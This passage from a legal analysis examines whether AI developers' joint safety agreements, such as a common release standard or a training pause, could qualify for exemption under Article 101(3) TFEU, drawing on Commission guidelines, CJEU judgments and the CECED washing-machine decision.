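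The nearest equivalent of the tyre is a model that is safer for the customer who uses it. An AI agent that stays within its instructions does not delete the customer's files, leak confidential data or break into a stranger's network, which the customer might have to answer for. Businesses would pay for that safety, so it is a qualitative efficiency on any reading. The benefit also includes some reduction in catastrophic risk, because a fault that makes today's agent ignore a small company's instructions might lead to a loss of control in a more capable one. Preventing misuse is harder to count as a benefit to customers, since a model that refuses to help make a pathogen is no more useful to honest customers and less useful to dishonest ones. Stating the benefit this way therefore leaves out most dangers to people other than the customer.

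Timing is a further difficulty for the release standard. In discussing consumers' share of the benefit, the Commission returns to its tyre example, with two manufacturers who bring a much safer tyre to market three years early but raise prices by 5%. It considers that customers probably gain overall. Under the release standard, customers would get a safer model, but later. The developers would have to show that, without the standard, customers would have received a dangerous model rather than the same safe model a few months sooner.

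Finally, an agreement that makes accidents rarer reduces the cost of supplying AI, because a developer that causes an accident may have to investigate it, take a model offline, compensate its customers and pay more for insurance. The Commission also counts lower industry-wide costs, which could include the cost to other developers when one company's accident makes customers distrust them too. A developer could estimate the saving as an insurer would, by multiplying the cost of each kind of incident by the fall in its probability.

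This works best for the least serious accidents. A developer cannot pay more than it owns, so an accident that kills a million people costs it no more than one that only bankrupts it. The hundreds of billions of dollars of damage from the botnet that Amodei feared might already be more than some developers could pay.

Developers can plead all of these efficiencies together, since the Commission accepts that one agreement may produce several. Even together, the efficiencies would leave out most of the reduction in harm to people who are not customers. This may not matter for the testing agreement, which restricts competition little, if at all. The omission is a serious problem for the training pause, because the Commission expects larger benefits from more restrictive agreements and the main reason for a pause is to reduce that harm.

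### What the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines add

The European Commission took a more generous approach in the sustainability chapter of its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines. The chapter covers any form of cooperation between competitors that pursues a sustainability objective. The Commission describes sustainable development broadly, as a society using its present resources in a way that leaves later generations able to meet their own needs. It includes economic and social development as well as the environment. The Commission's list of example objectives, which ends with "etc.", includes addressing climate change, upholding human rights, "fostering resilient infrastructure and innovation", reducing food waste and ensuring animal welfare.

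The chapter's reasoning is close to the developers' own. The Commission starts from negative externalities, which are harms to others that producers and consumers do not sufficiently take into account. It wants public policy and regulation to address these harms first, but accepts that companies can cooperate to address those that remain. A developer that releases a dangerous model too early creates such an externality. But by the same reasoning, developers should not claim credit for reducing risks that the AI Act already requires each of them to reduce.

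On the first condition, the Commission understands efficiencies "in broad terms". It lists cleaner technologies, better conditions of production and distribution, more resilient infrastructure, better products, fewer supply chain disruptions, faster launches of sustainable products and information that helps consumers compare products. Companies need objective, concrete and verifiable evidence of the efficiencies they claim. If they claim that an agreement reduces water contamination, for example, the Commission asks them to explain how and to estimate by how much. It does not ask them, at that stage, to show that cleaner water makes a product cheaper or better.

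For AI developers, this is probably the most useful passage in the Commission's guidance. If less contaminated water is an efficiency in itself, a lower risk of an engineered pandemic might be one too, and the developers would not have to restate it as a saving on tests. An official could answer that the Commission was applying its 2004 Guidelines, not replacing them, and had in mind benefits from particular ingredients, technologies and production processes. Environmental protection also has its own Treaty article, Article 11 TFEU, which requires the EU to consider it in all policies. Even so, the passage is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the narrow reading.

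The Commission is stricter about the second condition, under which customers must get a fair share of the benefit. It recognises three classes of consumer benefit. "Individual use value benefits" come from using the product, as when organic vegetables taste better. "Individual non-use value benefits" come from a customer's concern for others, as when a customer buys a washing liquid because it pollutes less water, although it cleans no better. "Collective benefits" reach a wider section of society whether or not the individual customer values them. Companies may rely on one class or combine several.

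An AI agent that obeys its user has individual use value. To show non-use value, developers would need evidence that customers would pay more, or wait longer, for a model that endangers fewer strangers. The Commission accepts surveys but warns that people's stated preferences may differ from what they buy. It also tells companies not to project their own preferences onto consumers, so a chief executive's essay is not enough. The subscribers who sued in *Buist* allege that a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less, and a survey would have to show that customers as a whole feel differently.

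Collective benefits are more promising, because a catastrophe large enough to threaten society would threaten the customers too. The companies must prove that the benefits exist or are likely, define who receives them, and show that their customers are among those people or substantially overlap with them. They must also show that the customers' share of the benefits outweighs the harm the agreement does them. In one of the Commission's examples, drivers who buy less polluting fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of the benefit can count. In another, people who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton are unlikely to live where the cotton grows, so the local environmental benefit counts only if they are willing to pay for it.

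AI customers resemble the drivers, since using a chatbot does not itself protect anyone from a pandemic. They include more than paying subscribers, because the Commission counts indirect customers, such as those who buy a service from a company that uses the model as an input. The Commission warns that a substantial overlap between customers and beneficiaries is less likely when a benefit is spread over a large section of society. This warning makes sense when most of the benefit goes to people who are not customers, but it is less relevant to a danger that reaches everyone.

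Still, only the customers' share of the benefit counts, so the lives an agreement saves among people who never use AI, or among future generations, are left out. Excluding future generations is odd, because the chapter begins with their needs.

The Commission's position on market coverage is more helpful. A collective benefit will often require an agreement that covers much of the market, even though wider coverage usually worries competition officials more. If only two of ten washing-machine producers abandon their more polluting models, customers can still buy polluting machines from the other eight. The sample agreements cover most of the market, although a developer outside them could still release a dangerous model.

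The Commission also deals sensibly with the lack of data. It gives particular value to reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations, which for AI would include a government institute's reports on its tests of dangerous capabilities. If nobody can quantify a benefit, the Commission may consider other evidence if it shows a clearly identifiable and more than marginal positive impact on customers. The Commission admits that there is little experience of measuring collective benefits.

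### The Commission's own examples, and its safe harbour for standards

A hypothetical agreement in the European Commission's sustainability chapter, similar to the real *CECED* decision on washing machines, shows how much a claim can depend on private benefits. All the producers agree to phase out their least efficient machines, which make up about 35% of sales. People who would have bought those machines pay at least €40 to €70 more, but the average buyer recovers the difference through lower electricity and water bills within one to two years. The environmental benefits are additional, and count only to the extent that other rules have not already dealt with the pollution. The Commission thinks the agreement would probably qualify for the exemption. AI developers could not point to a similar saving on their customers' bills to make up for a delayed model.

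Another example, about fat in processed food, is closer to safety. Manufacturers with 70% of a national market agree on recommended fat levels after a government-funded think tank publishes research on the subject. The Commission doubts that this restricts competition at all. If it did, the Commission expects that better information and better health would outweigh the loss of choice for consumers. The Commission does not require anyone to put a price on health here. However, the people whose health improves are the ones who eat the food.

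The chapter contains a "soft safe harbour" for standards, with six conditions. Some affect the release standard's design and its effect on quality. The others require that the parties exchange no more sensitive information than the standard requires, and that companies that did not help to write it can adopt it later on non-discriminatory terms. The Commission excludes agreements that limit the parties' output of the products concerned, which counts against the training pause. The release standard is a less clear case. It keeps some models off the market, but the Commission's examples of sustainability standards include agreements to phase out plastics and fossil fuels.

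The safe harbour does not help define an efficiency gain, because a standard that qualifies for it is unlikely to need the exemption under Article 101(3).

### Whether AI safety is a sustainability objective

The most obvious argument relies on "resilient infrastructure and innovation". The phrase echoes the ninth of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, to which the European Commission refers. One target under that goal is reliable and resilient infrastructure that supports economic development and human well-being. An agreement that prevents AI agents from breaking into power grids or hospital networks makes infrastructure more resilient in the ordinary sense of the word. Protection against biological weapons is much harder to fit under this heading. "Innovation" suits joint safety research, but companies that have agreed to stop training large models would struggle to argue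 that they are fostering it.

Human rights would cover more of the danger, since a catastrophe that kills large numbers of people plainly threatens the right to life. But this argument is too broad, because almost every safety measure protects somebody's life. An official might ask whether manufacturers of lifts or fireworks could also claim to be pursuing sustainability. The Commission's human rights examples mostly concern workers, such as child labour and living wages.

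Elsewhere in the chapter, the Commission places agreements outside Article 101 if they only ensure compliance with sufficiently precise rules in a binding treaty that a state has not fully implemented or enforced. This is unlikely to help developers. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for example, sets out general principles rather than a limit on computing power or a pass mark for safety tests.

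Product quality is the safest and least ambitious argument. A model that is safer for its user already counts as a better product under the 2004 Guidelines, so the developers hardly need the sustainability chapter for this. But the argument would again leave out the danger to everyone else.

They could also rely on the definition. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would compromise future generations' ability to meet their needs more thoroughly than pollution would. However, the definition is about using resources, and none of the listed objectives concerns weapons or the loss of control over a new technology. The list is not exhaustive, so an official could reasonably decide either way.

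Whether AI safety is a sustainability objective matters less than it might seem, because sustainability agreements are not a separate legal category and the same four conditions apply to every agreement. The Commission justifies counting collective benefits by analogy with its older rule on related markets. If drivers' share of cleaner air can count because they breathe it, AI customers' share of a lower risk of disaster should be able to count because they are protected too, whether or not it is called a sustainability benefit. Developers should therefore argue that AI safety is a sustainability objective, but should not rest their whole claim on that argument.

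### The APM Terminals letter

In July 2025 the Commission applied its approach to a real agreement. Electric & Hybrid Marine Technology's *European Commission issues guidance on joint purchasing and technical specifications* reports that the port operator APM Terminals asked for informal guidance in December 2024. It wanted to work with other operators to buy battery-electric straddle and shuttle carriers, which move containers around ports, and to set minimum technical specifications for them. Most carriers in European ports run on diesel. According to Arnold & Porter (2025), the agreement was meant to overcome the higher cost of electric carriers and the incompatibility of suppliers' charging systems.

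The Commission concluded that the agreement raised no concerns under Article 101, subject to conditions. Its guidance lasts five years and covers only the European Economic Area. Squire Patton Boggs' *European Commission Issues Informal Guidance On A Sustainability Agreement For The First Time* notes that this was the Commission's first informal guidance on a sustainability agreement.

For AI developers, the letter is encouraging mainly as a matter of procedure, because a company with a new kind of public-interest agreement asked a question and got an answer in about seven months. The letter does little to widen the first condition, because reducing carbon dioxide emissions is a standard example of a sustainability objective. At the same time, the Commission cleared a plan for joint negotiation of patent licences in the car industry. Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance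 on port equipment sustainability agreement* (2025) points out that both projects concerned upstream purchasing or negotiation and were open and voluntary. The port operators wanted to bring better equipment into use sooner, whereas a training pause would keep better models from customers for longer. An agreement may also raise no concerns because it does not restrict competition, in which case the Commission need not decide what counts as an efficiency.

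### The 2026 merger guidelines

The Commission has gone further on mergers. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that it published draft guidelines in April 2026 and adopted the final version on 7 December, for mergers notified from January 2027. The draft introduced a "theory of benefit", which lets merging companies explain how their deal helps competition, alongside the Commission's theory of harm. McDermott's *A new era for EU merger control* explains that the draft distinguished direct efficiencies, such as immediate cost savings, from dynamic ones, which take longer and include gains in innovation, sustainability or resilience.

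Reduced AI risk might count as resilience or security, both of which the draft merger guidelines recognise as consumer benefits beyond price and quality, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines*. Weil's *Scale on up* also found references in the draft to critical technologies and defence readiness. But Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* describes resilience as "including security of supply", which suggests that the Commission was thinking at least partly of whether customers can still get chips or medicines in a crisis. An agreement that protects networks from AI-enabled attacks might fit that idea, though one that makes engineered pandemics less likely fits it less well.

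The Commission also kept its traditional requirements in the draft. As Cleary Gottlieb explained, companies must be able to verify the benefits and show that they result from the merger and reach the customers it would otherwise harm. The Commission therefore recognised more kinds of benefit but kept the rule that excludes most of the people an AI safety agreement would protect.

EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that, in the final version, the Commission recognises sustainability and resilience as "important competitive factors" and gives guidance on efficiencies that take longer to appear. The Commission also explains when member states may intervene in a merger that does not harm competition in order to protect their legitimate public interests. The EU Merger Regulation includes public security among those interests. A sceptical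 official could cite this power against the developers, because it lets governments protect public security outside the analysis of efficiencies.

The merger guidelines are only an analogy. They explain how the Commission decides under the Merger Regulation whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition, not whether an agreement meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). The analogy is reasonable up to a point, since the regulation also requires the Commission to consider technical and economic progress that benefits consumers. But merging companies combine permanently, and the Commission reviews large mergers in advance. The parties to a safety agreement remain competitors and must judge its legality for themselves.

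In the 2004 Guidelines, the European Commission wrote that efficiencies generally come from companies integrating their activities and combining their assets. The testing agreement does this to some extent, because the parties pool their tests and incident data. Developers in a training pause combine nothing, so they would find it difficult to use an argument from merger law. A national court hearing a claim under Article 101 is also free to ignore the merger guidelines.

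## What the EU courts have accepted as a benefit

National courts must follow the CJEU's interpretation of the Treaty, so developers who want the broad reading need a judgment that supports it. The CJEU consists of the European Court of Justice and a lower court, the General Court, which was called the Court of First Instance until 2009. Lawyers usually cite the European Court of Justice's rulings as the CJEU's. Neither court has decided a case about AI safety, and few of their judgments discuss the first condition at length. The earliest of these judgments refer to Article 101 as Article 85, its number at the time.

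### The test from *Consten and Grundig*

The basic test comes from the European Court of Justice's 1966 judgment in *Consten and Grundig*. Grundig, a German maker of radios and televisions, appointed Consten its only distributor in France and barred its other dealers from exporting to France. It also let Consten register a trade mark that appeared on every Grundig product, so that Consten could sue anyone else who imported them. The Commission found an infringement and refused an exemption.

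The companies argued that this protection improved distribution because, without it, Consten could not safely order stock in advance, recover the cost of launching the brand, or provide guarantees and repairs. The court rejected all of these arguments because a rival importer already offered a free guarantee and a paid repair service, without apparent harm to Grundig's reputation, and because uncertainty about future sales is a normal business risk.

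The European Court of Justice held that an "improvement" must consist of "appreciable objective advantages" that make up for the harm to competition. Not everything the parties gain from their agreement counts. The EU courts still use this test. It does not contain the word "economic", which supports the broad reading. But the court was explaining what counts as an improvement in the production or distribution of goods, and had not been asked about any other kind of benefit.

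The court rejected Consten's argument that it would not have accepted the contract without protection from competition, because this had no connection with improving distribution. A developer who says that it would never delay a model unless its rivals did too is making a similar argument and could expect the same reply.

The size of the benefit also matters under the test, because a small advantage cannot compensate for a serious restriction. Suppose a training pause cuts the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. On average, that saves 1,000 lives. The benefit is very large if a court counts all of those lives, but it may be too small to justify the pause if the court counts only the money the pause saves developers and their customers.

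### Jobs in *Metro* and *Remia*

Supporters of the broad reading often begin with the CJEU's *Metro v Commission* (1977). SABA, a German electronics manufacturer, sold only through dealers it had approved. Metro, a self-service wholesaler with lower prices and fewer services, did not meet SABA's conditions and complained to the Commission. The Commission cleared parts of the system and exempted others until July 1980. The exempted parts included agreements that required wholesalers to order six months ahead, hold stock and reach a turnover SABA considered adequate. Metro asked the CJEU to annul the decision, and lost.

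On the first condition, the CJEU relied mostly on ordinary commercial benefits. The six-month contracts made supplies steadier and let SABA adapt its production to demand. SABA also paid wholesalers for repairs under guarantee and provided the spare parts. The court added that forecasting supplies was "a stabilizing factor with regard to the provision of employment", which counted because it "improves the general conditions of production, especially when market conditions are unfavourable".

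Employment therefore supported a conclusion the court could have reached without it. The reason given was also economic. The court did not say that jobs are good for workers or that the Treaty protects them. Developers can still take two helpful points from this passage. The people who kept their jobs need not have been SABA's customers, and the court did not ask how many jobs the forecasts would protect.

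Elsewhere in the judgment, the CJEU said more broadly that the requirements of competition "may be reconciled with the safeguarding of objectives of a different nature". The objective it went on to describe was the survival of specialist wholesalers and retailers alongside newer, cheaper kinds of shop. That objective concerns how goods reach consumers, which is very different from preventing a pandemic, so the passage gives less support for pleading other public aims than the quotation suggests out of context.

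SABA also had a stronger case than the AI developers would have. It held between 5% and 10% of the German market for home electronics and faced lively competition. The CJEU warned that the outcome could be different if similar systems multiplied and drove out self-service wholesalers, whereas the sample AI agreements cover most of the market from the start. The court also allowed the Commission a good deal of discretion, but developers who assess their own agreement have no Commission decision for a court to defer to.

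The employment argument came up again in the European Court of Justice's *Remia* (1985), but this time it failed. Nutricia, a Dutch maker of health and baby food, sold its sauce business, Remia, back to the former owner in 1979 and promised to stay out of the Dutch sauce market for ten years. The following year it sold a second company, Luycks, to a subsidiary of the American group Campbell, and Luycks had to accept the same ban. The Commission thought four years were enough for Remia to establish itself, so it treated the rest of the ban as a restriction of competition and refused to exempt it.

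The companies replied that the sale had achieved economic progress by saving jobs, and that Remia and its jobs could survive only if the ban lasted ten years. The court confirmed, for the reason it had given in *Metro*, that preserving employment is one of the aims an exemption may serve. But it upheld the refusal because the companies had not shown that extending the ban beyond four years would improve production or distribution or promote progress.

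Developers who agree to a six-month training pause could have the same problem. If safety researchers need only two months to finish their tests, the benefit of those tests cannot justify the whole pause, and the developers must show what the other four months add.

*Remia* also gives the narrow reading some support, because the European Court of Justice said that companies must give the Commission evidence of the economic justification for an exemption. But it accepted in the same judgment that saving jobs could be part of that justification, so it did not read "economic" very strictly.

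ETUCLEX, a legal database of the European Trade Union Confederation, correctly cites both judgments as cases in which the CJEU took "social aspects" into account (ETUCLEX's *Remia BV v. Commission of the European Communities*), but employment did not decide either case in the companies' favour. The Court of First Instance also gave jobs only a supporting role in *Matra Hachette*, which concerned a car plant that Ford and Volkswagen planned in Portugal.

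### Public-service television in *Métropole télévision*

The Court of First Instance, then the lower EU court, came closer to the broad reading in *Métropole télévision* (1996). The case concerned Eurovision, the system through which members of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) bought sports rights together and shared their coverage. The EBU had 67 active members, most of them public broadcasters. Under its rules, a new member had to have a duty to serve the whole population of its country. It also had to offer varied programmes, including some for minority interests whatever their cost and audience, and to produce or commission a substantial share of its programmes.

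M6, a private French channel, applied five times to join the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) without success. In June 1993 the Commission exempted the EBU's Eurovision system for five years. It found benefits in joint buying, in a shared transmission network and in the access that the EBU promised to non-members. M6 and three other private broadcasters, from Italy and Spain, challenged the decision.

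The court accepted that the Commission could rely on public-interest considerations, as part of an overall assessment, when it granted an exemption. It did not require the Commission to restate them as lower costs or better products. The judgment is the clearest judicial support for the broad reading, and developers have good reason to cite it.

They should also mention that the court annulled the exemption, since their opponents will. The court did so because the Commission had not shown that the members' public mission required exclusive rights to sports events. The phrase "overall assessment" suggests that the court expected public-interest considerations to be weighed together with other benefits, and it did not say whether those considerations could be enough alone.

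Relying on *Métropole* today raises a further difficulty. In 1996 only the Commission could grant exemptions, and the court was describing what the Commission, as a public authority, was entitled to consider. An opponent could argue that a company assessing its own agreement, or a judge in a damages case, does not have the Commission's freedom to weigh public interests. The developers would answer that Regulation 1/2003 changed who applies the four conditions but could not change what the Treaty means. This seems the better argument, although a judge may still be reluctant to make the kind of policy choice the Commission used to make.

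The Commission exempted a revised version of the Eurovision system, but the Court of First Instance annulled that exemption too in *Métropole télévision* (2002). According to the CJEU's press release, the EBU's rules generally prevented competitors from showing events live even when no EBU member was using the live rights. Developers who control a common safety test would need to treat companies outside their group more generously than the EBU did.

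### Whether the gain must be economic, and who must receive it

In the case behind the CJEU's 2009 *GlaxoSmithKline* judgment, the company's Spanish subsidiary charged wholesalers more for medicines they exported than for those they resold in Spain. The company argued that exports from Spain to countries with higher prices reduced the income it used for research, so limiting them would lead to more new medicines. The Commission refused an exemption. The lower court annulled the refusal because the Commission had not examined this argument properly, and the CJEU agreed, even though it considered the pricing system a restriction by object.

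The benefit in *GlaxoSmithKline* was innovation, so the case did not test whether a non-economic gain could count. But the CJEU's approach to proof is useful for a safety agreement, because the court accepted that the benefit may lie in the future and need only be sufficiently likely. It also held that the company did not have to spend all the extra income on research. This is more generous than the Commission's 2004 Guidelines are about the link from profits to research. After the judgment, an authority should at least examine the evidence for such a link before rejecting it.

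However, the CJEU did not exempt the pricing system, and it was not discussing an event that the agreement was meant to prevent. If a court asked whether a safety agreement had probably prevented a catastrophe, rather than whether it had probably reduced the risk of one, almost no agreement to guard against a rare disaster could qualify for exemption.

In *Asnef-Equifax*, three years before *GlaxoSmithKline*, the CJEU considered a Spanish register through which lenders shared information about borrowers. It thought such a register would not normally restrict competition if the market was not highly concentrated, lenders could not identify each other from the data, and all lenders had access on equal terms. If the register did restrict competition, the court thought it could still help prevent borrowers from taking on too much debt and make more credit available overall, which it called objective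 economic advantages.

The word "economic" supports the narrow reading. But the court was willing to treat protecting people from the harm of excessive debt as an economic advantage. A developer could make the same argument for sharing incident data to stop an AI agent from emptying a customer's bank account. The comparison is weaker when the agent would have harmed someone who is not a customer, because borrowers are the lenders' own customers.

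The CJEU also held that a court must consider the effect on all consumers in the relevant markets, not on each one individually. This mattered because some borrowers would pay higher interest or be refused a loan once lenders could see their records. On that reasoning, a few AI subscribers who would rather have a new model immediately, regardless of the danger, could not defeat the exemption merely by showing that they were worse off.

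*MasterCard* (2014) is less helpful. When someone paid by card, the shop's bank paid a fee to the cardholder's bank, and the card scheme set a default level for that fee. This restricted price competition between the banks that served shops. MasterCard argued that the fees supported a system from which cardholders also benefited. The CJEU agreed that a court should consider advantages on a connected market as well as on the market where competition was restricted. But it held that when the customers in the two markets are not substantially the same, advantages to one group cannot by themselves compensate for harm to the other. The shops also had to receive appreciable objective advantages, and MasterCard had not proved that they did.

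Opponents of a safety agreement could cite *MasterCard* against any argument that relies only on benefits to bystanders, because AI customers must benefit too. Those customers would benefit if the agreement averted a catastrophe that threatened everyone. But the judgment does not establish that the benefit to bystanders would also count. Cardholders used the same payment system as the shops, whereas a person whom an AI agreement saves from a pandemic may have no connection with the AI market.

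### Solidarity payments and young footballers

In *European Superleague Company* (2023), which also ruled out reliance on *Wouters* for restrictions by object, the CJEU used the Commission's term "efficiency gains" for the first condition. It defined these gains as the appreciable objective advantages that an agreement makes possible in the sectors or markets concerned, which keeps the test from *Consten and Grundig*. Supporters of the narrow reading may welcome the newer term, but the court did not say that every advantage must be financial. The plural "sectors or markets" may also allow some benefits outside the market where competition suffers.

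Part of the case concerned the exclusive control FIFA and UEFA claimed over the sale of media and other commercial rights to their competitions. The two bodies and several governments argued that selling these rights centrally raised money for "solidarity" payments to smaller clubs, amateur football and the training of young players. The CJEU found this convincing at first sight. It reasoned that large clubs need opponents, and that small clubs find and train some of the players large clubs later employ. It added that genuine solidarity strengthens football's educational and social role.

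That last remark is the nearest modern equivalent to the passage about jobs in *Metro*. In both cases, the court mentioned a social benefit after an economic one. The payments help produce players and keep competitions interesting, which improves what broadcasters and viewers buy. The CJEU also required proof of a real and concrete benefit for each group of users, from clubs to television viewers, and left the Spanish court to decide whether the federations had supplied it. A promise to spend money on safety research would need similar evidence of where the money went and what it achieved.

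On the same day, the CJEU decided *Royal Antwerp*, which concerned rules requiring clubs to include a minimum number of "home-grown" players in their squads. Under UEFA's version, at least eight players in a squad of 25 had to have trained for three years, between the ages of 15 and 21, with their club or another club in the same national association. Supporters said the rules encouraged clubs to train young players. The CJEU treated this as a possible efficiency gain but left the Belgian court to decide whether the rules had that effect.

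Training has educational value for the teenagers, most of whom will never play professionally. It also produces football's future workforce, so the benefit is closely tied to production. AI developers could make a comparable claim if the testing agreement trained more safety evaluators for the industry, but not simply by saying that fewer people would die.

More recent judgments have added little on what counts as a benefit. In *FIFA v BZ* (2024), the CJEU considered the transfer rules too broad to be indispensable, whatever gains they might bring. The football judgments of 2026 mainly concern the scope of Article 101(1) and give the developers no clear example of public safety satisfying the first condition of Article 101(3).

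### From stable jobs to preventing a catastrophe

The best argument from *Metro* is that a catastrophe would damage the general conditions of production far more than unstable employment at an electronics company. Factories need workers, electricity, transport and customers, and a severe pandemic or a long power grid failure could deprive thousands of companies of all of these. If a court can count an agreement's contribution to steady employment, it seems odd to refuse to count its contribution to keeping the workforce alive. On this argument, production remains the aim of the first condition, and safety counts because production depends on it.

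This argument also doesn't require putting a price on every life. In *Metro*, the CJEU accepted the link between supply forecasts and employment without a calculation, although a modern court would expect better evidence. Developers could show how an agreement prevents one way a disaster could happen, then describe the production that the disaster would interrupt. *Métropole* would support them if an authority objected that their real motive was public safety.

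But the link to production was much closer in *Metro*. SABA's forecasts helped to stabilise employment in making and selling the products that the agreement covered. An AI safety agreement might protect bakeries, steelworks and hospitals with no connection to the parties. If "general conditions of production" covers all of them, it could also cover agreements to pay for flood defences, reduce traffic accidents or discourage smoking, since each helps some people to keep working. Developers could reply that they must still prove an appreciable benefit and satisfy the other three conditions. That reply has some force, but a court may be unwilling to read the first condition so broadly that it excludes few agreements.

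The training pause is also harder to justify under *Metro*, where the agreement benefited employment by making supplies more regular. In a pause, developers interrupt the production of new models now to reduce the chance of a much larger interruption later. That later benefit could outweigh the present interruption, but *Metro* does not show how to compare them.

A more modest argument, closer to the case, would rely on the reliability of AI supply. After a serious AI accident, a government might order several models offline, and customers would lose the service without warning. Developers could make such interruptions less common by sharing incident data. That benefit resembles SABA's steadier supply of televisions, and a court could accept it without deciding whether public safety counts for its own sake.

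None of the EU judgments discussed here exempted an agreement because of a non-economic benefit alone. National courts and authorities have also applied Article 101(3) since 2004, and one of them may have granted such an exemption. But the developers have no leading EU precedent for asking a court to approve an agreement solely because it prevents deaths.

Scholars disagree about how much the case law supports the broad reading. In *Block Exemption Regulations and Public Policy*, Brook (2022) counts individual exemptions among the traditional tools for weighing public policy against competition. Brook prefers block exemptions, which exempt a whole category of agreements, partly because they rest on wider political consensus. The thesis *Agreements That Mitigate Climate Change and the Prohibition of Anticompetitive Agreements*, however, calls it debatable whether Article 101 pursues public-interest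 aims and cites the legal scholar Wolf Sauter, who describes the supporting case law as limited. Sauter's caution seems justified, because the courts often mentioned a public benefit and then decided the case on other grounds.

Developers would therefore do well to present their benefits in the order the CJEU used in *Metro*, starting with safer products, faster repairs and more reliable service, then adding the lower risk of catastrophe as a further advantage. This is practical for the testing agreement, which has real commercial benefits. It is much less practical for the training pause, which offers few economic gains to put first, so the public benefit would have to justify most of the restriction.

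## The washing-machine decision and other Commission exemptions

Before May 2004 only the European Commission could grant individual exemptions, and it sometimes explained in detail how it had weighed a public benefit. *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (European Commission, 2000) gives the fullest explanation. Lawyers call this decision, numbered 2000/475/EC, *CECED* after the association of appliance manufacturers that asked for it. The Commission allowed almost a whole industry to stop making inefficient washing machines, partly because this would reduce pollution. The year in the title appears to be a misprint, since the EU's economic and social committee (EESC, 2004) dates the approval to 24 January 2000.

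### What the manufacturers agreed

EU rules sorted washing machines into seven energy classes, from A (the best) to G, by how much electricity they used per kilogram of washing. In September 1997 the manufacturers agreed to stop making machines in classes E, F and G in the EU, or importing them into it, after the end of that year, and to do the same with class D after the end of 1999. They made exceptions for a few types, such as very small machines. An independent notary collected each company's sales figures and gave the others only the totals.

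The parties, which included Bosch-Siemens, Electrolux, Whirlpool and Miele, together held about 90% of the market in the European Economic Area, and about 95% after two more manufacturers joined. The AI developers in the sample agreements are in a similar position.

The Commission found that the ban had the object of restricting competition. Customers would lose choice, because classes D to G had accounted for 1,718 of the 2,730 models available in 1995, although they made up only 10–11% of the machines sold in 1997. Some manufacturers already concentrated on the better classes, and the agreement assured them that their rivals would not offer the less efficient machines, which was valuable in a market that had stopped growing. Bringing a machine up to class C added €6.30 to €60 to its production cost, or 1.2% to 11.5% of the average selling price, so the Commission expected the cheapest machines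 to become more expensive.

The Commission exempted the agreement anyway, until the end of 2001, so a restriction by object can qualify for exemption in practice as well as in theory.

### The value of the electricity and the cleaner air

The manufacturers' association expected the agreement to cut washing machines' electricity use in the EU by 7.5 terawatt-hours a year by 2015, compared with total use of 38 terawatt-hours in 1995. The Commission thought the agreement would also make the improvement faster and more certain. At the rate of progress between 1978 and 1994, a 20% gain in efficiency would have taken eight years, but the agreement was likely to achieve it in four.

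The Commission calculated that buyers would recover the higher purchase price through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months, depending mainly on how often they used the machine and what they paid for electricity. A washing machine lasted 12 years on average, so buyers would save 3.6 to 16 times the extra cost over its life, leaving interest aside.

The other benefit was less pollution from power stations. The Commission took the association's estimate of the emissions avoided by 2010 and put a price on each tonne. Multiplying the two gives the following values:

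| Pollutant | Tonnes avoided | Value per tonne | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 3.5 million | €41–61 | €143.5–213.5 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 17,000 | €4,000–7,000 | €68–119 million |
| Nitrous oxide | 6,000 | €3,000–5,000 | €18–30 million |
| All three | | | €229.5–362.5 million |

The Commission concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra that buyers would pay for their machines. It did not publish those assumptions, the number of machines affected or the total extra cost, so nobody can reproduce the result from the decision. The emissions figures seem to be annual, because 3.5 million tonnes is roughly what power stations would emit to generate 7.5 terawatt-hours. If so, and if the benefit was the avoided pollution alone, a ratio above seven implies that buyers would pay at most about €33–52 million extra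 per year.

The missing steps matter less than they would in a closer case, because even if the Commission had overestimated the benefit to society by a factor of six, the benefit would still have exceeded the cost.

### Whether cleaner air would have been enough on its own

The Commission added that the environmental results would have given consumers a fair share of the benefits even if the buyers of washing machines had gained nothing individually. This statement attracts supporters of the broad reading to *CECED* because, on its face, it means that an agreement can qualify even if the customers who pay for it do not benefit individually.

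However, the sentence is about the second condition, the fair share for consumers. On the first condition, the Commission reasoned that a machine that does the same wash with less electricity is technically more efficient, and that one that provides the same service with less pollution is *economically* more efficient. It therefore treated pollution as a cost of washing clothes, even though the person doing the washing does not pay it. A supporter of the narrow reading can accept this without conceding that the environment counts as a public goal in its own right. An AI developer could likewise argue that expected damage to strangers is a cost of supplying AI, and that a safer model supplies the same service at a lower total cost.

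The sentence was also hypothetical, because buyers did save money. When it summed up, the Commission relied on those savings together with the gain in energy efficiency and the ratio of benefits to costs. It never had to decide the case on cleaner air alone, and the decision would have been harder if buyers had lost money.

The Commission did not ask whether the people who bought washing machines were the same people who would breathe the cleaner air. This hardly mattered for sulphur dioxide, because between 77% (in Sweden) and 96% (in Spain) of households already owned a machine. But carbon dioxide accounts for about three-fifths of the total in the table, and it harms people all over the world, including those who will never buy a European washing machine. The Commission still counted the full value of avoiding that harm. Under the 2023 sustainability chapter it would count only the customers'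 share, so a developer who relies on *CECED* for benefits to people who aren't its customers should expect officials to cite the later text.

At the time, the Commission listed lower emissions among the agreement's "important consumer benefits", according to a news report on vLex, a legal database. In its annual report for 2000, it went further and mentioned the benefit to future generations, as Brook (2019) points out in *Struggling with Article 101(3) TFEU*.

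### Comparing washing machines with AI models

Under both the release standard and the washing-machine agreement, competitors who supply nearly the whole market refuse to sell products below a common standard, partly to protect people who are not their customers. However, the evidence in the two cases is very different.

Washing machines cause pollution every time someone uses them. The manufacturers could use the number of machines sold in each energy class to calculate how much electricity was saved, and engineers knew roughly how much a power station emitted for each unit of electricity. The notary could check progress every year. AI developers could report each year how many models had failed the common test, but catastrophes are too rare for engineers to have a similar figure for how likely each failed model was to cause one.

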